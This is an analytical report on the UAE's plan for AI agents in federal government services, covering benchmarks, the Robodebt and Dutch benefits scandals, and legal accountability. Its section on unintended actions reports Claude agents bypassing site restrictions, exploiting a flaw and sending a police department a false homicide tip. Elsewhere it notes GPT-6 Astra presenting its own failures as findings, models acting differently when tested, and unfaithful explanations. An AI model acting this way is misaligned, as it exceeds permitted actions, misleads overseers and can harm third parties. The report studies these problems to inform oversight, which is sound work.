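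Agents may save the most time in administrative offices, where many employees are citizens. The government still needs foreign doctors and teachers, so it would make no sense to dismiss them because agents can do an Emirati clerk's job. The government might therefore keep the clerk, let agents do much of the work and save very little money.

Young Emiratis could lose out even if nobody is dismissed. The federal government appointed 5,370 people in 2025. If it stopped replacing employees who leave, graduates it would otherwise have hired would miss out, and counts of job losses wouldn't include them. Nidal Al Tunaiji, a Council member, was already complaining in 2025 that graduates were on waiting lists while ministries returned unspent hiring money to the budget.

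Private companies offer an alternative to government jobs that barely existed a generation ago. They now employ more than 190,000 citizens, according to Gulf News' *More than 190,000 Emiratis now employed by UAE private sector*. But Dubai is urging those companies to adopt agentic AI too, so a graduate who can't find a junior office job in a ministry may also have trouble finding one in a bank.

A long hiring freeze would eventually hurt the ministries too. New officers learn to make sound visa decisions by preparing hundreds of ordinary files, which is work that agents are supposed to take over. If a ministry stops hiring beginners, in ten years it could have few employees who know the work well enough to review its agents' decisions.

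## How often automated decisions go wrong

Australia and the Netherlands used automated systems to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Officials in both countries demanded money from large numbers of people who didn't owe it, and kept doing so for years after complaints began. Official inquiries have since examined what went wrong.

### Robodebt

Australia's social security agency, now called Services Australia, ran a scheme commonly called Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. The agency says the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015.

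Benefit payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Robodebt instead divided a person's income for a longer period, typically a year, evenly across the fortnights. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the agency raised a debt. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme describes this method in a text reposted by Self-Employed Australia.

Suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefits. The job then ends, and the student claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Using invented rates, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. The student earned A$20,800 in the year, which averages A$800 a fortnight over all 26.

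| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What the average implied |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$275 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$325 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$4,225. The student reported every payslip honestly and owes nothing.

The division in this example is correct, but the assumption that people earn the same amount all year is a mistake. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Whiteford warned about the problem in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income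 averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money, according to the legal magazine LSJ. That could mean finding payslips from a job they had left years earlier. The agency deducted the debt from people's benefits if they still received them, and could otherwise send debt collectors or take their tax refunds.

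Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme noted that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government took almost three more years to stop raising debts from income averages alone. In 2020 it cancelled the debts based on averaging, and the Prime Minister apologised. The commission's final report, published in July 2023, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

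Compensation has taken even longer. A class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved a second one on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. It provides A$475 million for the victims, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people registered, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. People who asked for an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

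The affair has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, more than the debts it tried to collect, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The article also reports that some victims went without food and some took their own lives.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays a benefit toward childcare costs. About 583,000 households received it when the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the office. From 2013 the office used a risk classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

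The model used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality, and adjusted itself as it learned, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The tax office also kept secret blacklists of people it suspected of fraud, some because of unsubstantiated tips. Being on a blacklist raised a parent's score, according to an article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, and people could not find out why they were on it.

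A model that learns from past investigations can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose two groups of 10,000 families each make errors in 5 per cent of their applications. Officials investigate 1,000 families in one group and 100 in the other, and find 50 errors in the first and 5 in the second. If the model learns from the number of errors found, it will rate the first group as ten times riskier, although both groups have the same error rate. Officials will then investigate the first group even more. Removing nationality from the indicators might not prevent this, because a postcode can reveal much the same information.

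A high score only sent the application to an official for review, but the official wasn't told why the score was high. For years, the office demanded the full benefit back even for small mistakes, such as a missing signature. The office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

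The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, more than seven years after the model was introduced. That November the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It fined the ministry another €3.7 million the next year for a blacklist of suspected tax fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl (2022). The government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those with larger losses. According to BTW Media, official progress figures in 2026 still don't prove that every family has been fully compensated.

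A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 blamed the model, but also politicians who wanted tougher enforcement, laws that left officials little room for leniency, and courts that upheld harsh decisions. If the model had chosen families at random, many of them would still have lost their whole benefit over a signature, though the model did affect who suffered. As recently as May 2026, a commission urged the Netherlands to halt data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

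### What still applies to agents

Neither country used agentic AI. Robodebt applied a fixed formula. The Dutch model could learn, but it only produced a score and didn't choose what to do next. A good agent might therefore avoid some of their errors. For example, an agent that saw the student's benefit claim begin just after the job ended could have asked for the payslips.

An agent would ask for payslips only if the ministry let it. Australian officials also knew how to ask for them, but the scheme was designed to save them that work. An agent told to rely on the yearly average would write more persuasive letters but raise the same false debts.

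The Dutch case also shows that having an official in the process is not enough to prevent wrong decisions. The risk model was at the second degree of delegation at most, because an official reviewed the file. But an official who sees only a high score has little information beyond the suspicion itself. The UAE's tax auditing agent will need to give auditors the reason for each flag, and auditors will need time to read it.

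Nationality poses a harder problem in the UAE than in the Netherlands. Visa rules can lawfully differ by nationality, so visa software can't ignore it. The government would have to test whether nationality also affects decisions where it should make no difference, such as whose documents the software flags as suspicious.

### How well current agents do office work

Recent tests give some idea of how reliable agents are now. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standard it sets for its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

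Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it, so the 65 per cent figure doesn't mean the models completed that share of the tasks. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A government agent could make a similar mistake by concluding that an applicant had no record when the database connection had failed.

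Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

These results probably understate how well agents would handle routine government work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement, and renewing a licence is more clearly defined than planning research. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, so the test makes AI look worse than it is across the whole job.

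Tests closer to government services give mixed results. Artificial Analysis (2026) had agents carry out work in business software across eight areas, including customer service and personnel. It checked only whether the databases were correct at the end, which is also what matters most to someone renewing a visa. The best model in July, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 51 per cent of the tasks.

| Test | Work | Best result |
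|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Eight business areas | 51 per cent |
| Zapier's AutomationBench | Customer support | 46 per cent |
| Zapier's AutomationBench | Personnel | 43 per cent |
| Zapier's AutomationBench | Finance | 65 per cent |
| ORGWorld, December 2026 | Simulated nine-hour workdays | 70 per cent |

The ORGWorld benchmark tested whether AI agents could get through a changing, simulated workday while following an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). A ministry that chose a cheaper model on FedAI could therefore get a much worse service than the one it saw demonstrated.

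An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 90 per cent of applications and always fails on the rest, while another has a 90 per cent chance of success on every application. Both average 90 per cent, but if each handles every application eight times, the first succeeds all eight times on 90 per cent of them and the second on only 43 per cent. With the second agent, two people with identical applications could get different answers.

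*τ-bench* (Shunyu Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how reliably an AI agent handles customer service. The agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline, must follow the company's written policy, and repeats each task several times. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt. When it tried each shop task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them. Today's models are far better, so these figures don't show how an agent would perform now, but a ministry could use the same method on its own services.

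### Unintended actions on real websites

An agent can also do something nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a software flaw, got around restrictions or submitted a sensitive form it should not have. Some of these cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

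Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

A list of incidents doesn't give an error rate, because it leaves out how many tasks the model completed without trouble. The cases do show that an agent can treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task, which matters for a government that wants agents to carry out long procedures across several databases. The police tip also suggests a risk from agents outside the government. Mira and the ministries' own forms will receive applications from agents that residents and companies use, and some of those applications could contain invented facts.

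Safety tests can also make agents look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results considerably, so some models may fail because they guess the purpose wrongly. Whether the results of tests before launch are good or bad, a ministry therefore also has to check samples of the agent's real decisions.

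### How small errors add up

A high success rate on each step can still produce many failures over a long procedure. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the case has *n* steps, the chance that it gets all of them right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For a case with 20 steps:

| Success rate for each step | Cases with no error | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|---|
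| 99 per cent | 82 per cent | 182,000 |
| 99.9 per cent | 98 per cent | 20,000 |
| 99.99 per cent | 99.8 per cent | 2,000 |

If a case takes 20 steps and any mistake makes the result wrong, an agent that makes one mistake in a thousand steps would get about 2 per cent of cases wrong. To get 99.9 per cent of cases right, it could make only one mistake in about 20,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that any mistake spoils the case and that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a badly scanned passport or an unusual family situation causes trouble at several steps. Clustering reduces the number of failed cases. In the extreme, an agent with a 99 per cent success rate per step could get every step wrong in 1 per cent of cases and make no mistakes in the others, so 99 per cent of cases would succeed instead of 82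 per cent.

But clustering also means that the same people keep getting wrong decisions. Robodebt's formula, for example, worked well for people with steady pay but was repeatedly wrong for people with irregular work.

Checks can greatly improve the result. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a check after each step catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes. The error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the share of successful cases rises from 82 to 98 per cent. A single check at the end that catches nine out of ten faulty cases would do about as well, leaving roughly 18,000 failures per million cases. If it also raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of the correct cases, someone would have to review another 41,000 files.

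However, a check only helps if it can reveal the mistake. If the official record contains the wrong date of birth, a second agent that reads the same record will confirm the error. Rechecking Robodebt's arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, but a phone call to the student's former employer would have exposed the problem. Rechecking a few cases from the original evidence can therefore be more useful than running the same automatic check on all of them.

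An agent can also hand a case over to an officer when it is unsure. The applicant then waits longer, but that is much better than a wrong refusal. A useful error rate would count these cases separately, since an agent that hands over 10 per cent of cases and is nearly always right in the rest could be very valuable.

### The comparison with human clerks

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that clerks make mistakes too, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. Clerks misread dates and apply rules differently from one another. Errors also add up over long procedures for them, so a clerk who gets 99 per cent of steps right, with no checks, would make a mistake in 18 per cent of 20-step cases.

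Human error rates can be high. In the American food aid programme SNAP, state reviewers recheck a sample of cases, and federal reviewers recheck some of those. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that overpayments and underpayments in the 2024 financial year came to 10.93 per cent of the benefits paid. The figure doesn't measure officials' errors alone, because it includes applicants' mistakes and states use software to work out the payments. Still, an agent that halved these errors would help many families.

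An agent's error rate should be compared with that of officers on the same kind of case. If agents handle the simple renewals and officers handle the difficult applications, the agents can have a lower error rate even if they are worse at both. A ministry could avoid this by having agents decide a random sample of old applications, then asking experienced officers to judge the agents' decisions and the original ones without knowing which are which.

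The sample also has to be large. An agent with a 1 per cent error rate has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake, so a perfect score in a much smaller pilot proves little. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 error-free cases.

A lower average error rate isn't always better. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 5 per cent of visa renewals, more or less at random, while an agent wrongly refuses only 3 per cent, nearly all from applicants whose names have several English spellings. Those applicants may be wrongly refused at every renewal. Someone wrongly refused by an officer has a better chance on reapplying, because the next officer may read the file differently. But a ministry that finds the agent's fault can correct it for everyone at once, which it couldn't do with hundreds of officers.

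The UAE's official accounts of the Agentic AI Project include neither rate, and the target of improving accuracy by 90 per cent has no published baseline. A ministry should measure its employees' error rate before it converts a service, because afterwards it could only recheck old files. Those files may not record the phone call or counter conversation that led an officer to approve an unusual case.

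## Who answers for a decision made by an AI agent

Someone who gets a wrong decision needs a person or an office that can correct it. This is harder to arrange when an AI agent makes the decision than when an official does, because the fault may lie in a database, a rule, the model or its instructions, and a different organisation may be responsible for each.

A hypothetical case shows how UAE law would treat a decision made by an AI agent. In spring 2027, an accountant in Sharjah applies to renew the residence visa of a spouse he or she sponsors. The ICP, the federal identity authority, lets an agent decide renewals alone, which is the fourth degree of delegation. The family has moved and signed a new lease, but the municipality's database still shows the old one, which has expired. The agent finds no valid lease and refuses the renewal on 3 May.

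### Sixty days to object

The accountant's main remedy is to ask a court to revoke the administrative decision. Article 3 of the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (42) of 2022 Promulgating the Civil Procedure Code* (2022) gives people 60 days to do so. The period starts when the authority publishes the decision or notifies the person, or when the person is shown to have learned of it in full.

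The accountant can also complain to the ICP, which interrupts the 60 days. The ICP then has 60 days to decide, and must give reasons if it rejects the complaint. If it doesn't answer in time, the law treats its silence as a rejection. After either kind of rejection, the accountant has a new 60 days to go to court.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May | The agent sends the refusal |
| 20 May | The accountant complains to the ICP |
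| 2 July | Last day to go to court, had there been no complaint |
| 19 July | The ICP's time to answer runs out |
| 17 September | Last day to go to court if the ICP never answered |

Up to 137 days could therefore pass between the refusal and the start of a court case. The complaint extends the deadline for the lawsuit, but Article 3 doesn't suspend the refusal in the meantime. If the old visa and its grace period ended on 30 July, the spouse would owe 50 dirhams a day in fines, or 2,450 dirhams by 17 September. The accountant could sue earlier or ask a judge for an urgent order, but many applicants wouldn't know that.

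A complaint extends the deadline only if it follows the procedure in the relevant legislation. The accountant could tell Mira that the refusal is wrong, think this was a formal complaint when legally it wasn't, and miss the deadline while waiting for a reply. Mira should therefore say whether a message counts as a formal complaint and give the date by which the ICP must answer.

These dates come from the 2022 text. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 changed the rules on filing appeals, among others, according to Clyde & Co's *The submission of the grounds of appeal* (2026). Anyone with a case should check the current version.

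The lawsuit should go to the federal courts because the ICP is a federal body. Under the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (32) of 2022 On the Federal Judicial Authority* (2022), the courts of first instance have circuits for administrative cases, where one judge normally decides. Three judges hear an appeal, and some cases can go to the Federal Supreme Court. The law guarantees everyone the right to litigate, which should include foreigners. Courts can hold hearings remotely, so the family might be able to continue the case after leaving the country.

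### Who must give reasons, and who can reverse the refusal

Article 3 requires reasons only when an authority expressly rejects a complaint. It doesn't require them for the original refusal, although other rules on residency might. An authority can therefore reject a complaint without explanation by staying silent for 60 days.

The quality of the reasons matters as much as the duty to give them. A notice that the application "does not meet the requirements" would not tell the accountant what to fix. If it stated that the municipality's database showed a lease that ended on 31 March, the accountant could send the new lease the same day. Abu Dhabi's food import pilot links each result to a written rule, which is a good model as long as applicants see the link too.

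Either the ICP or a court can undo the refusal. The ICP is faster, but Article 3 requires "the competent administrative authority" to decide the complaint without specifying that a person must do it, so the ICP could give complaints to a second agent. That agent would find the same expired lease in the same database, as would a human officer who checked only the database. Whoever reviews the case needs permission to accept the signed lease over the official record, which could conflict with the Cabinet's April policy of treating digital records as the official source.

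A court needs a legal ground to revoke a decision. One ground, according to Hadef & Partners' *Challenging administrative decisions of government in the courts*, is that the authority used its power for a purpose that doesn't serve the public interest. That ground fits an official who refuses a visa to settle a private quarrel, but not an agent that read an outdated record. Courts in civil-law countries commonly also revoke decisions that misapply the law or were made by someone without the authority to do so, and those grounds fit the accountant's case better.

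If the residency rules give an official the power to refuse, the accountant could argue that a refusal no official made has no legal force. An Australian court considered a related problem in 2018, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. The tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle his debt, including interest. Two of the three judges ruled against him, holding that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one.

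The same reasoning could hurt the accountant. If an agent had approved the renewal, the ICP might later argue that no official had approved it. A short law could prevent both disputes by stating that an agent's decision counts as the ICP's own and binds it as an officer's would.

### The data protection law leaves government out

The country's general data protection law, the *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021), seems to offer what the accountant needs. Under Article 18, people can object to decisions that result from automated processing, especially those that affect their legal position, and ask for a person to review them. Under Article 13, they can ask for information about such decisions. The definition of automated processing also includes systems that work with "limited human supervision and intervention", so an organisation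 couldn't avoid the rule just by having an employee click "approve".

But Article 2 excludes government data, government bodies that control or process personal data, and personal data that security and judicial authorities hold. Hiring a private company to run the agent probably wouldn't bring the case under the law, because the company would be handling government data, although the law doesn't define that term.

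The law would give the accountant a right to ask for human review if a phone company's software turned them down for a contract, but it gives no such right when the ICP's software refuses to let the spouse stay in the country. The law's definition of an establishment includes even companies wholly owned by the government, so the gap mainly concerns ministries and authorities.

There are reasons to exempt government from parts of a law like this. A tax office can't let people withdraw their consent to taxation, and the police can't tell every suspect what they know. But neither reason justifies denying someone an officer's review of a visa refusal. The Cabinet could give people the right to have an officer review federal bodies' decisions and leave the rest of the exemption in place.

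Extending Article 18 as it stands would give people only a limited right to object to automated decisions. They couldn't object if another law required the automation or if they had consented to it beforehand. The ICP could rely on the first exception if its own rules required automated processing, or on the second if applicants had to accept it to use Mira. In either case, the duty to have a person review the decision on request still seems to apply, and that is the part the accountant needs.

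Customers of private companies can't rely on the law much yet either. The Cabinet was supposed to issue detailed regulations within six months of the decree, by March 2022. According to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), the regulations had still not appeared in June 2026, and the Data Office, which was meant to receive complaints, never became fully operational.

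On 14 June 2026 the government announced a new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which takes over the Data Office, the AI Office and the digital government section of the telecoms regulator, the TDRA. Its tasks include setting AI standards and making federal bodies comply with them. Before the merger, the TDRA's role included making sure that AI tools on government portals followed federal standards, according to Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025). The new authority is now more likely than the TDRA to issue any binding federal standard for agents.

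Omar Al Olama, the minister in charge of the new authority, also promotes the use of agents in government. Having both roles gives the authority influence with ministries, but a finding against the ICP's agent would embarrass him. The accountant would find it easier to trust a complaints office with its own director, appointed for a fixed term.

### The charter and other guidance

In mid-2024 the UAE issued a 12-principle Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence. It stresses "the irreplaceable value of human judgment and human oversight" for correcting errors and biases, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2025). It also calls for openness about how AI systems reach decisions. The charter would support nearly everything the accountant wants, and a lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful authority should do,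 but it isn't binding, so a judge could ignore it.

The Oxford institute also lists a non-binding 2023 guideline on adopting AI in government services. The institute found no comprehensive AI regulation in the UAE as of September 2025. Legal review of the refusal would therefore rely mostly on the general rules for administrative decisions, which lawmakers wrote for officers and paper files.

Health is a partial exception. In October 2026 Abu Dhabi's Department of Health published a framework for AI systems that carry out clinical work. It covers research, authorisation and oversight, and makes physicians' accountability a central principle, according to Emirates 24|7's *DoH publishes AI Clinician Framework to guide responsible research* (2026). The framework belongs to the emirate and is separate from a planned federal law on AI in health. Health rules could affect a residency case if software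 misread an X-ray from the medical test, but they wouldn't cover a mistake about a lease.

The framework's approach could still be useful elsewhere. A doctor who relies on AI is still an identifiable person who can lose their licence, but the refusal of the spouse's visa involves no such person.

### Who pays for the harm

Suppose the ICP reverses the refusal in late September. By then the spouse has lost a teaching job and three months' salary at 9,000 dirhams a month. Including the fines, the family has lost about 29,500 dirhams, plus any legal fees.

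The accountant would most likely bring a claim against the ICP. Article 10 of the procedural code provides for serving papers on a public body's legal representative, which implies that a public body can be sued. An agent has no money and no legal personality, so the accountant couldn't usefully sue it.

The harder part is showing that the ICP is liable. Latham & Watkins wrote in 2025 that the negligence rules in the 1985 civil code could apply to a carelessly designed or overseen AI system. The code also made people responsible for harm from machines under their control. A new Civil Transactions Law replaced it on 1 June 2026, according to Global Law Experts' *UAE Dispute Resolution 2026* (2026). It is not yet clear how courts will apply the new law to a government AI agent.

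The ICP could reasonably argue that the agent followed the rules, that the municipality was late in updating its database, and that federal policy required it to trust that database. The accountant could reply that the ICP knew such records are sometimes out of date and should have asked for the lease before refusing. I expect a court would find the accountant's argument stronger if the ICP had already received similar complaints.

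The ICP might then try to recover the money from the municipality or the company that supplied the agent, but supply contracts often cap what the supplier has to pay. Efforts to recover the money should not delay the family's compensation. If claimants like the accountant first had to work out whether the database, the model or the rule was at fault, few would claim, especially for losses smaller than a lawyer's bill. The ICP could instead cancel the fines automatically when it reverses a refusal, and pay modest claims without a lawsuit.

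### Ministers' teams and the agent control tower

The government has announced several kinds of oversight since April. Under the May framework, ministers lead the teams, so a senior person is politically responsible for each agent. But a minister won't read the accountant's file, and the Prime Minister is assessing ministers on how fast their ministries adopt AI.

On 14 October 2026 Emarat Al Youm reported that Al Olama, at a panel discussion in Dubai, had revealed a "control tower" for AI agents across the federal government. The tower records what the agents do and how they reach decisions. AI systems and employees can audit these records continuously, which is meant to reduce the risk of agents straying from their assigned course. Sky News Arabia presented his announcement as the first time the UAE had disclosed the tower.

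The tower's name suggests more control than its description does. Air traffic controllers give pilots instructions, but the tower is described as recording and auditing agents while they run. Al Olama's reported remarks leave it unclear whether it can stop an agent or only alert somebody who can. If the FedAI gateway works as a checkpoint, it might be able to stop an agent by blocking its requests.

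It is also unclear which employees see the records. ICP employees would be checking their own employer's agent, while employees of a central office would be more independent but know less about visas. The reported description doesn't cover access for applicants or judges, who would need the record of a particular case to find out what went wrong.

In the accountant's case, the tower might show that the agent requested the lease record, received an end date of 31 March and refused the renewal a second later. An auditing system would probably not flag the decision, because the agent followed the rule and used the official database. The tower's record becomes useful only after the accountant complains, when an officer can use it to find the cause in a minute.

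The tower could be better at spotting patterns. If the agent normally refuses 20 renewals a week in Sharjah because of expired leases, and one week refuses 300, an audit should reveal the jump. Someone could then discover that the municipality's database was six weeks behind, perhaps before most of the families had complained.

The records of an agent's actions will be more reliable than its explanations. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models often switched to "A" and then gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Those models are old, but the experiment shows why an auditor should check which records an agent opened and test whether changing one fact changes the result, instead of relying on the agent's written reasoning.

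### The argument that nobody will be responsible

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the UAE's plan reckless in an article in the Taipei Times. They argue that with agentic AI it is no longer clear who made a decision or who is in charge: "The system decides, updates itself, and moves on". One of their examples, similar to the accountant's case, is a migrant worker who loses residency because the software can't interpret an employer's filings.

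They warn that an agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, and that its decisions build on one another, so the cause is hard to trace by the time the harm appears. They also object that people have to prove the software is wrong, when the state should have to justify its decision. They cite Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms cut disabled people's home care by 20 to 50 per cent until courts ordered a halt.

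According to the Indian magazine The Week, individual ministries and federal bodies remain responsible for their AI agents. Agents get more freedom to carry out and coordinate work, but officials set priorities and keep "judgment over consequential matters", and the magazine says the UAE isn't handing government decisions to machines. It presents this as the UAE's approach without attributing it to a named official, so it is weaker evidence than a published rule would be.

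The official reply is largely right about legal responsibility. The ICP legally made the refusal, and the accountant knows whom to complain to and whom to sue. The American examples partly support this, because courts stopped the algorithms, though only after people had lost care.

The critics are right about the burden of proof. The accountant has to show that the lease is valid, even though the mistake is in the government's database, and the spouse suffers the consequences of the delay. The UAE's rules don't reverse this.

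Their point about tracing the cause depends on the records. An agent can document its decisions better than an officer, who may not remember months later why a file looked wrong. But if a supplier installs a new model after a wrongful refusal, running the case again might produce an approval, and nobody could reproduce the error. To prevent this, the ICP would have to record which version of the model and instructions the agent used for each decision, and keep the old versions at least until the time for complaints and lawsuits had passed.

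Responsibility inside the government is a more serious problem. The ICP can blame the municipality, the municipality can blame the policy that made its database official, and the supplier can point out that the model read the record correctly, and each would be partly right. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. AI agents make it worse by involving more offices in a single decision.

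The promise about consequential matters also needs a definition of "consequential". If the ICP classifies whole services, it could reasonably call visa renewals routine, because it presumably approves most of them. If it instead classified outcomes separately and left refusals to officers, the agent would have passed the accountant's case to an officer on 3 May.

### How a human decision can become nominal

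Requiring an officer to make the final decision doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks about it. If an office receives 1,000 cases a day, one officer working eight hours without a break would have about 29 seconds for each.

| Daily review | Time for each case | Total time | Full-time officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 2 minutes | 33 hours | About 4 |
| All 1,000 cases | 10 minutes | 167 hours | About 21 |
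| 50 proposed refusals | 10 minutes | 8 hours | About 1 |
| 50 proposed refusals and 50 random approvals | 10 minutes | 17 hours | About 2 |

In two minutes, an officer could open the accountant's file, see the expired lease and confirm the refusal, but would not have time to ask for the new lease and call the municipality. A quick review can therefore add an official's name to the agent's mistake without improving the decision.

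The last row is a much better use of officers' time. The figure of 50 refusals is invented, but if refusals are a small share of cases, two officers could study every refusal and still check some approvals. Reviewing all 1,000 cases for two minutes each would take twice as many officers and catch fewer of the errors that hurt people.

Human oversight can also fail for reasons other than workload. Ben Green examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are often unable to perform the checks these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make a poor system look safe. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a related danger the "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. An officer who confirmed the refusal after 29 seconds would be in that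 position.

Still, officials don't always defer to software. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands, including one with civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. That is encouraging, but officials with hundreds more files waiting may defer more than people in an experiment.

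Officers may also have an incentive to agree with the agent. Agreeing may only take the press of a button, while an officer who disagrees has to write an explanation and may get the blame if the applicant turns out to be dishonest. The ICP could require a short written reason for both choices. It could also have officers judge some files before they see the agent's recommendation.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court reached this conclusion even though an employee of the lender had formally refused the loan. A UAE rule for government could use the same test and treat a refusal as automated if officers nearly always confirm what the agent recommends.

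### What would make review real

In 2026 the think tank ORF Middle East held a closed roundtable on agentic government. Participants wanted people to be able to reach a human decision-maker, appeal easily, and have decisions that affect their rights reviewed or reversed. They also agreed that designers should make agents auditable, traceable and reversible from the outset. They would start with frequent, low-risk services such as parking and licence renewals. They would keep human judgement central in immigration, so by their standard an agent should not have refused the spouse's visa.

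Traceability would give the accountant the record behind the refusal, with its source and date. An appeal would let the accountant take the new lease to an officer who can accept it, preferably with an answer within days. A system that refuses in seconds doesn't need 60 days to retrieve its own records, though that limit made sense when an officer had to find a paper file.

To reverse the decision, the ICP would have to issue the visa, cancel the fines, have the municipality correct the lease record, and notify any office that had acted on the refusal, such as the one that licenses teachers. It should also search for other families the agent refused because of the same outdated database. Otherwise only those who complained would get their visas back.

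The roundtable also suggested naming an official to oversee each highly autonomous system. In Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, Aben Pagar of the consultancy Konexo said that every AI system should have a designated owner throughout its life. In the accountant's case, that owner should rank below the minister and have enough time to read the complaints and enough authority to switch off refusals. Pagar also warned that governance in the Gulf is often stronger in strategy documents than in daily operations.

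Several participants wanted a "kill switch" to halt an agent that behaves unexpectedly. A complete halt would also stop thousands of ordinary renewals. A better switch would stop only refusals based on leases and send those cases to officers, while approvals continue. The ICP would need to test it regularly, because an untested switch may not work when needed.

Two of the participants' proposals were independent certification before an agent goes into service and legislation before large-scale deployment. The UAE is moving in a different order. It launched its first agents in May 2026, and it has described a self-assessment for deciding whether software qualifies as agentic. Waiting for a full AI law could delay useful services for years, and simple tools such as renewal reminders don't need one. But a short Cabinet decision on refusals could be ready before Mira starts in March 2027.

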